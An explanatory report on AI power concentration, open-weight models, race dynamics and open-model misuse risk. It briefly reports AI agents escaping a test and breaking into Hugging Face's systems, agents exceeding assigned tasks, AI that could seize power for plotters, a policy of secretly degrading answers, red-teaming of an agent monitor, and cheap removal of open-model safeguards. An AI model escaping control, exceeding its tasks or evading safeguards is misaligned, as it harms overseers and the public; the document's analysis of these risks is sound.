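A company that secretly developed a very capable AI would still have no army. Its computers would need electricity and maintenance, and the police could cut the power. Robots that could replace soldiers would have to be built in factories, which would take years and be hard to hide. Private firms have long produced the steel, explosives and electricity that armies depend on, yet governments have kept control of armed force. Anyone who seized one country would also face others with nuclear weapons.

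These obstacles make a takeover by a software company much less plausible, at least while people still run most of the physical world. They protect less against a president or general, who already has an army and only needs to reduce the number of people who might refuse an order. The obstacles also may not last, because a government that has spent ten years automating its forces may have removed most of them itself.

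To keep their circle small, plotters would also have to trust AI with work that few humans could check, and an AI willing to overthrow a government for them might not hand them power afterwards. This risk could deter sensible plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead, and their attempt to seize power could end with everyone losing control of the AI.

Secrecy also helps prevent theft. A model's weights are harder to steal when fewer people have access to them. Thieves can learn what is worth stealing from news of an important capability, and details of a company's safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Kokotajlo replies that China will know anyway. That may be true of a major intelligence service, but it is less convincing for criminals and smaller states, which might learn of a capability only from a public announcement.

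Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors. Some outside scrutiny has already worked this way. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic got useful criticism without publishing the design, much as the wartime contractors in Gross's study could share secret inventions with one another. But Anthropic chose its reviewer, and a company with something to hide could refuse outside review altogether.

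### One project or several

If secret development by companies is dangerous, governments might merge the companies into one supervised project. Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the main considerations in its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | With no Western rival to beat, developers have more time for safety | Regulation can slow every company, and companies also compete to look safe |
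| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause | China might pool its efforts in response, and a large bureaucracy might be slow |
| Theft | There are fewer systems to defend, and the government can help | One great prize attracts heavier attacks, and the government can help several companies too |
| Power | A charter could limit what the project may do | Rivals can expose abuses and have to sell their best AI to keep up |

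Bostrom's urn of inventions suggests another reason to want fewer projects. If each of three projects has an independent 10 percent chance of building a system that escapes human control, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. Merging them would lower the risk to 10 percent only if the central project were as careful as each of the three. If losing outside critics raised its risk to 27 percent, the merger would not make anyone safer.

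Size affects the risk of theft in a similar way. A central project that replaced three companies of a few hundred people each with an organisation of several thousand would have fewer networks to protect but more employees to bribe. It would be safer only if better vetting and security more than offset the risk from the larger staff.

Forethought judged it very unclear whether a single AI project would be better than several, and urged readers who were confident that it would be to reconsider. It tentatively guessed that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project could have checks written into its charter, and could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the project might ignore these rules once it was powerful enough. Companies with close rivals have to offer their technology to others or lose business, whatever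 their leaders promised.

Competition protects against this only while the rivals stay close. If one company automates its research and pulls far ahead, the country ends up with a single dominant project anyway, without a public debate about whether to have one and without a charter. Anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast in full therefore has less reason to rely on competition and more reason to want outsiders inside the leading company early.

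Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an AGI project so successful that it becomes, in effect, a world government. That possibility would strengthen the case for a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, under temporary rules, instead of by a company or a single country. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The argument is about who should own the first AGI project if it might end up ruling, so someone can accept it and still doubt that AI companies should be merged now.

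Government control of AI laboratories became less hypothetical in 2026, when the US Department of War and Anthropic clashed over military uses of AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the confrontation led people to ask when a government would decide that a laboratory was too important to leave in private hands. The dispute was public, which is some evidence against Kokotajlo's expectation that company leaders and the executive branch would keep quiet together. It also suggests that companies can check a government that wants to use their technology, which they could no longer do if they merged with the government.

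Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) also argues for public ownership, but on financial grounds. The best models are expensive to train and lose their value within months as newer ones appear, so the companies may never earn a lasting profit. The article proposes that the government turn them into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail. But public ownership would not guarantee democratic control. Los Alamos and Livermore are national laboratories, and for decades voters did not know how many weapons were built from their designs.

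### Rivals, a commons or a balance

Konwinski rejects the idea that a few well-meaning companies can be trusted with the most advanced AI, and gives an example from 2026. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected and the company reversed course. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to decide. The episode also shows why internal deployment is harder to check. Outsiders used the product affected by the policy, which gave them a reason to object and some standing to do so.

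Konwinski wants a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and philanthropists share powerful computers and advanced models, so that scientists can study the best AI without joining a secretive company. The precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open when telephone and computer companies had reasons to close them. Even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, a weakness in the analogy that Konwinski partly concedes. It could train independent experts and find errors that companies miss, but it could not by itself restrain a company whose internal models were far better than any in the commons.

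Ball argues for a balance of power rather than maximum decentralisation. No company or small group of companies should control the economy, but malicious individuals should not be able to harm millions easily either. Decentralisation also does little about AI that acts on its own. Ball cites a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not authorised.

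These principles would limit OpenAI as well as its rivals. Ball quotes James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" do not stop people who want power, and that warning also applies to principles on a company's blog. Competitors, courts or citizens can restrain a developer only if they have some power that the developer can't take away.

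## Does giving AI away spread power?

Developers can't take back an AI model once people have downloaded it, so those people keep whatever power it gives them. Elon Musk gave spreading this power as a reason for founding OpenAI. In a remark that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group would have powers that everyone else lacked. Whether this works depends on what people can do with a copy and what else they need to use it.

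### What people gain from a copy

A business that rents a closed model depends on what the provider will allow. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that leading closed models would not analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards classified the work as hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter came out the same month, while the US government was considering restrictions.

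People who have a copy of a model can also adapt it for users whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and compares the choice to one between being a free yeoman and being a corporate serf.

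Open models also hold prices down for people who never download one. Anyone with enough servers can sell access to an open model, and competition among these sellers limits how much more the developer of a slightly better closed model can charge. Mozilla found that the lowest price for using a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly sixtyfold in 45 months, though better chips and more efficient models account for part of the drop.

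Competition can remove a seller's markup but not the cost of running the model. Moonshot charged only modestly less for Kimi K3 than American companies charged for comparable closed models. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their former level.

### How far open models lag

A copy of an open model is better protection if it is nearly as good as the best closed model. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of four months between open and closed models, up from around three months in October 2025. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla instead measured the gap by the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person.

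Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares nine tests with public questions to eight with private questions.

| What the comparison measured | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla, September 2026) | about 4.4 months |
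| Hacking ability (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | about 7 months |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 8 to 10 months |

Open models probably look better on public tests because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The true lag on unfamiliar work may therefore be closer to eight months than four.

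The gap between open and closed models is wider for someone with ordinary equipment. On one widely used index, the best open model is three points behind the best closed one. But according to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server is ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip is 23 points behind. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of nearly ninety laptops with 32 gigabytes apiece.

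Although nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, its developer can decline to release the next one. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if open releases stopped, the best closed models could a year later handle tasks nearly eight times as long as the best downloadable ones, up from about 1.7 times in September 2026.

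Developers do change their minds about whether to release their models. Meta had made its name in AI with downloadable models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba had kept its largest models closed, then announced in July that it would release one. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that Chinese laboratories first released their models because they needed users, attention and feedback. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* adds that giving K3 away could spread it far beyond Moonshot's computers. A company that took the lead and had plenty of servers would have less reason to give its models away.

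### Many users, little revenue

Open models are popular with developers. Mozilla's 2026 survey found that 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. In August, eight of its ten most used models were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

Large businesses mostly pay for closed models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that three providers handled about 88% of the requests that American companies' live products send to language models over the internet. The World Economic Forum article treats this as a reason to want open weights, since three companies can set terms for everyone else. The estimate is also evidence that years of open releases had not prevented this concentration.

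The two sets of figures are compatible because they count different things. Wing, another venture capital firm, reports in *Kimi* that open-weight models processed 29% of the text on a similar service run by Vercel but earned under 4% of the money. Low spending is partly a sign of success, because users are getting AI cheaply. But revenue pays for the next model, so the companies that earn the most can keep moving ahead.

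Open models are also harder to use in products. Developers in Mozilla's survey got them into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed models. The main difference between people who gave up on open models and those who kept using them was in their complaints about running the models, rather than about cost or legal compliance. A closed provider supplies servers, security paperwork and support along with the model, and a small business may prefer that to independence.

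### What the largest companies keep

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) object in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that people wrongly apply lessons from free software to AI. A volunteer with a laptop can change an ordinary program and run the result. Training a large model, or running one for millions of people, takes computing power, data and ways of reaching customers, and a company can keep these while giving the model away.

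Computing power is the most obvious of the three. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* quotes an earlier version of the argument, which describes computing power as scarce, extremely expensive and held by a handful of corporations that also sell access to everyone else. Konwinski, who favours openness, agrees that a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars in total and that universities can hardly get the computers they would need. A start-up that downloads a free model may therefore have to rent servers from Amazon or Microsoft. Both companies signed the July letter in favour of open weights, and so did the chip seller Nvidia.

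Preparing training data is also expensive, and few developers share the result. Distribution can become concentrated too. In August 2026 Stripe, a large payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter, a service many developers use to find open models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* cites PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI. Whoever controls such a toolkit can shape the designs and working habits that everyone else adopts by default, even though anyone can read the code.

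Later events partly counter Widder and colleagues' argument. Moonshot has raised far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet its K3 model ranked third on a leading index in July 2026, behind one model from each of them. Lambert thinks this is partly because catching up costs less than inventing the next method. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) also doubts that companies release models out of generosity, but expects others to gain useful knowledge as the companies compete for technological leadership.

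Moonshot's success shows that openness can let new companies join the leading group. But soon after launching K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them. Competition among more large companies is valuable because it makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but it doesn't give most citizens a say in what those companies do.

### When everyone has the same ideas

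In his 2016 paper on openness, Bostrom explained why sharing ideas could make computing power decisive. If every developer can use the same methods, they differ mainly in their computers and data. Rich countries and companies can buy more of both, so influence over AI would roughly match the existing distribution of wealth and political power.

Bostrom saw an advantage in sharing AI methods, because developers would then compete more on computing power than on secret breakthroughs. Groups in many countries can buy computing power, and governments can control it to some extent, so one group is unlikely to get most of it, whereas a single laboratory might make a secret breakthrough by luck. Openness about methods would therefore make it less likely that an obscure company suddenly became dominant, but it would do little for a poor country that had no power to begin with.

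Ideas might still matter more than computers, a case Bostrom illustrated in a footnote. Suppose a project needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at an average rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* researchers who share everything finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

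Let *ry* be 0.1, which gives one person about a 10% chance of finding each idea, and put ten researchers in the team.

| Ideas needed | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | about 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | about 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 293 times |

The team's advantage over the lone researcher multiplies with each idea the project needs. If other people have already published two of the three ideas, everyone needs only the last one, and the team's advantage drops from about 293 times to 6.6 times. Openness therefore helps small groups most when a project needs many ideas.

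Giving AI away could disperse power, but it could also let a small group win everything. Suppose a hundred lone researchers are competing with a team of ten. If each competitor must find all three ideas needed in secret, the chance that any of the hundred succeeds is about 8%, against 25% for the team. If only one idea is missing, and each of the 110 researchers is equally likely to find it first, there is about a 91% chance that one of the loners will. No particular loner is likely to win, but the winner will probably be someone whom no government or company is watching.

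Bostrom concluded that openness would raise the chance of a small group capturing the future if computers were already powerful enough for the last missing idea to set off very rapid progress. He called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power.

So far, AI has developed more like the case in which computers are scarce. Astral Codex Ten recalls that early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open, including its author, expected AI to be an algorithm that could leak and make anyone who had it a leading developer. Today people can download a strong model and adapt it, but they can't train its successor without a very large budget. This makes open release less likely to put one unknown group in charge than those critics feared, but it also means that open release takes less power from the companies that own the computers.

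In *All Watched Over* (2026), published on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares AI with computing in the 1960s. Computers then were huge machines made by companies such as IBM, and hobbyists later helped turn them into something a person could own. AI systems have instead been growing, because developers make them more capable by adding computing power, data and electricity. Barak fears that power could become concentrated by default, though legislators and institutions could still choose otherwise. He doesn't want any single party in charge, whether a government, a company or a well-meaning AI.

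Small models improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A person at home can therefore own roughly what only the leading companies had the previous year. That is enough for many ordinary tasks but may be of little use against a company that has this year's model and a data centre.

### Who would pay for the next model?

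Dean Ball, whose case for a balance of power came up earlier, argued in July 2026 that open weights could instead concentrate power in the state. His first premise, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), is that developers earn back a large part of the cost of training in the few months before rivals catch up. The number of months open models lag is therefore also a rough measure of how long a leading company can charge extra.

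In a post about Kimi K3, which Zvi reprinted in full in *On Kimi K3*, Ball argued that if free models keep cutting into AI companies' income, investors will put less money into data centres and new models. The state might then have to provide AI itself, as a kind of public infrastructure. Ball called this "full AI communism" and considered it a probable outcome if open models dominate. He wrote that when he worked in the White House, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away.

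Lambert agreed that open models reduce the leading companies' profits and will slow their investment, but he welcomed this. In his view, it leaves society more time to solve hard problems, gives more people influence and spreads useful AI through the economy. He did not foresee the state taking over, because he still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies.

Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026), writing for the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, reject the comparison with communism. They compare open models instead with the Linux operating system and other free programs, which destroyed the profits of commercial rivals but increased competition and innovation on the early internet. Ball replied that leading AI models need far more capital than ordinary software. Van Valkenburgh et al. grant this, but note that the internet also needed enormous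 investment in cables, routers and data centres. The analogy with internet infrastructure fits running AI models better than training them, because a company that lays a cable can charge for using it, whereas the developer of an open model can't charge everyone who runs a copy.

Van Valkenburgh and colleagues would therefore need to explain who pays for training. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, since companies already supply free software and earn their money elsewhere. Bostrom made a similar point in 2016. A mining company may profit from a technique its rivals can copy, because it owns ore that the technique makes accessible, and a software company may give away a program to sell advice on using it. Zvi accepts that Google gives away its Android phone software for such reasons, but doubts that giving away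 AI would be profitable at its present cost.

If this reply to Ball succeeds, it strengthens the objection from Widder and colleagues, because companies that make money from chips, servers or phones could afford to give models away while keeping control of what people need to use them. The outcome Ball fears would also be less alarming if many public bodies supplied models alongside private companies. The Swiss consortium that released a national model did not become the country's only AI supplier. The danger Ball describes would arise only if private development collapsed and a single government replaced it, and falling profits alone would not cause both.

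### A commons needs rules

AI could also be governed as a commons, rather than left to companies or the state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people would ruin any pasture they shared, because each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. Successful communities decide who may use a resource, how much each member may take and must contribute, how to catch cheats and how to settle disputes, and they let the people affected help change the rules.

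An openly released model is closer to Hardin's pasture than to Ostrom's fisheries, because anyone may take a copy and users make no decisions together. Copying the weights doesn't use them up. But computing power used by one person is unavailable to others, and someone must keep cleaning data and testing and maintaining models. Garrido-Merchán therefore extends the idea of a commons beyond models to data, computing power, testing and energy.

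Some existing arrangements already spread control of data and access to computing power. Members of a data cooperative own and manage their pooled records, much as credit union members own their bank. Some communities insist on collective control of their data, and the recordings behind the te reo Māori speech models carry a licence that leaves control with the people who gave them. Hospitals can use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. The BigScience project trained an openly licensed language model on supercomputer time granted by public bodies, and European and American programmes pool publicly funded computers for researchers.

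Most of these arrangements cover only one of the things a community needs. A cooperative with excellent data may still have to rent computers from a company that sets the terms. Researchers may get time on a public supercomputer but have no vote on who gets it next year. The main obstacles Garrido-Merchán lists include a shortage of computing power, members who take without contributing, and companies that call a product open while withholding the important parts.

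Joint control would also have to begin before a model is released, because a community cannot enforce its rules on copies that strangers already have. The community could still decide what data go into the next version and who may use the shared computers to train it. Open release would give people lasting power over AI only if they also shared in those decisions.

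## What are the dangers of open AI?

Open AI could be dangerous in two ways. First, it makes the race between developers closer, mainly because they share their methods, and a leader with rivals close behind may feel unable to stop and make a system safe. This could end badly even if nobody meant any harm. Second, when developers release a finished model, criminals and hostile governments can use it too, and nobody can take it back. Such misuse would be a problem even if only one company were developing AI.

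### The careful developer and the careless one

OpenAI began in December 2015 with a promise to make its AI freely available. Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which imagines a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and will test a system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and would win any fair race by skipping the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and build up a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes every discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing, so "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace.

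Alexander stated openly that the argument assumes AI will go from well below human ability to well above it very quickly, and that a powerful system will be hard to control without long preparation. If AI improves slowly and does what its users want, many developers will have similar systems and time to correct them. Alexander agreed that openness would then make the most sense. He also thought a company ruling the world would be far less bad than human extinction. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship almost as much as extinction could accept all his factual claims and still prefer openness.

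AI has not developed quite as he feared. Its abilities have grown over years rather than in a single month, and Dr. Amoral would now need an enormous data centre as well as the plans. But several companies have such data centres, and none of them can yet show that a very capable system will reliably do what it is told.

### Losing the freedom to pause

Bostrom made a similar argument that doesn't assume any developer is amoral. When developers share their methods, more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose that part of a safety mechanism can be built only after the rest of the system works, and that building it takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. In a large group of close rivals, at least one will probably skip the work.

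Making an AI safe might also make it less useful. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or its makers might have to limit what it can do. A developer far ahead of everyone else could accept these drawbacks until it found a better method or reached an agreement with other countries. In a close race, a developer that accepted them might lose its lead.

OpenAI's founders hoped that large numbers of AIs would keep one another in check. Sam Altman compared this to the way most humans restrain the few who are dangerous. Bostrom was doubtful, because having many AIs does not mean humans control any of them. Competition among early modern humans did little to protect the other human species. Openness could also make the AIs more alike, since developers who build on the same code may all copy the same flaw.

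### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

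A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance to about 55%, but a tenth of those wins would be disasters, so its chance of building a working AI falls to just over 49%. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so there is no risk of disaster.

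If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team can see that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2.

When both capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.1. The rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.1. To match that score, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.4. It wins the race, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If the capabilities are instead 1.8 and 0.6, even a rival that takes no precautions can't catch up, so the leader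 can be completely safe.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with capabilities 1.5 and 1.1 | Risk with capabilities 1.8 and 0.6 | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 60% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer when one team is far ahead and more dangerous when the two are close. In this example, the added danger outweighs the added safety on average. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little, but neither is ever safer than the teams having no information at all.

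The risk also depends on enmity and the number of teams. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they also know each other's. Adding a third team, with enmity back at 1, raises the three averages to 33%, 50% and 53%.

The model also shows why sharing methods worried Bostrom. If shared methods narrowed the gap between two teams from 0.4 to 0.1, and both knew it, the risk would rise from 60% to 90%. But sharing might also make the teams less hostile, and Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways to build trust. We can't determine from the model which effect would be stronger.

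The model also raises a problem for Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish the test scores of their best internal systems, since rivals would see the scores too. But Kokotajlo wanted people outside the companies to see the danger and respond, and the model includes no regulators, courts or voters. It also assumes that the winner takes everything. The model gives good reason to worry about publishing capabilities when nobody can restrain the competitors, but its percentages are not forecasts.

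### Are rivals already going as fast as they can?

If developers are already working as fast as they can, openness can't speed them up. Alexander suspected as early as 2015 that this was already happening, and the same belief later helped to change Kokotajlo's mind about openness. But this answers only part of Bostrom's argument. A developer that is far enough ahead can pause and still finish first, and openness would reduce its lead even if no one sped up.

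Developers can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

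The delay may make little difference to the world as a whole, because other companies are still training models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay of at least 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

That estimate is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how safe Anthropic's next model will be. Six weeks of security work could be well worth it even if the rest of the industry doesn't slow down. The delay is also an easier test than the one Bostrom had in mind, which was the last stage of the race, when pausing for six months might leave the leader with no influence over what came next.

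### Why nobody can recall a model

The company behind a closed model has several chances to stop misuse. Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can close a user's account, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If someone finds a way around the screening, the company can fix the screening for every user at once.

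A downloaded copy of an open model runs on a computer the developer can't see. This privacy helps a hospital protect its records, but it also hides what a criminal is doing. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that openness rules out many of the measures closed developers use to detect and disrupt misuse.

A developer that releases a model's weights can still train the model to refuse harmful requests. But this training mostly changes how the model responds rather than the information it contains, and anyone with the weights can train it again. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the next model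 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about $1,200.

Developers can't undo the open release of a model, so it is often worth waiting while they are still finding out what it can do. If keeping it closed turns out to be a mistake, they can release it later, although honest users will have had to wait too.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to finish its security checks and strengthen the safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. A company can enforce such a rule on its own servers, but not on copies that other people run.

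### More dangerous than what?

A model that can help criminals doesn't necessarily make crime worse, because criminals may already have tools that are just as good. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk that already exists.

To measure how much risk an open model adds, a researcher has to specify who might do what, how much of that harm already happens, and what defences exist. A model may write a convincing fraudulent email, for example, but the email still has to get past a spam filter. The researcher then has to look for evidence that the open model makes the harm more likely or more serious, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state any assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed existing studies of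 misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

How dangerous a new open model appears depends on what the researcher compares it with. It may help a criminal a great deal if his only alternative is a closed model that blocks most of his requests, but it gives him nothing if he already has an equally good open model.

The comparison can also mislead when it is repeated for every release. If each new open model makes attacks 10% more successful than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten of them attacks succeed about 2.6 times as often. A developer should also ask what attackers could do if the earlier models had never been released.

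### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could now also build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

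In one test Vonk describes, the models had to build a working attack on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In another, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time.

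One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

To work out the marginal risk of GLM-5.3, we should compare it with what criminals could get before its release, not with Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use. GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out in June, scored zero on a test where GLM-5.3 scored 4%. This suggests that GLM-5.3 added some risk, if success in a laboratory carries over to real targets.

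Other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In an assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though leading closed models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

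Anthropic's warning reopened an argument in which both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips such models need. Both sides' claims are therefore worth checking, and the results from CAISI and Irregular support Anthropic's claim about what GLM-5.3 can do.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers evidence that the alarm may be exaggerated, but the evidence comes from a different model and tells us little about how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, 41 tasks from the same set of browser attacks. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so about 20 times on average. About two months later, GLM-5.3 was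 succeeding at such attacks.

Nathan Lambert asked those who had warned of danger where the damage was. In early autumn, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks but not a new kind of threat.

A rush of critical flaws and more reports of hacking then followed, in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period that would be expensive and turbulent.

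Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

We can't tell how dangerous open models are from either the quiet weeks or the hectic ones. The number of flaws discovered also rises when defenders search harder, and it doesn't show whether attackers are using open models. Harm may also take time to appear, because Anthropic knew of patches for only a small share of the flaws it had reported. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview closed, which gave selected defenders about five months to use it before an open model caught up. They found more than 10,000 flaws with it, but fixing flaws is harder than finding them.

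### Safeguards that survive retraining

Open release would be much less dangerous if developers could build in safeguards that users couldn't remove. Some researchers have tried to train models so that later harmful training has little effect. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the later training could defeat two such methods.

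Never teaching the model the dangerous material may work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing texts related to biological weapons from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

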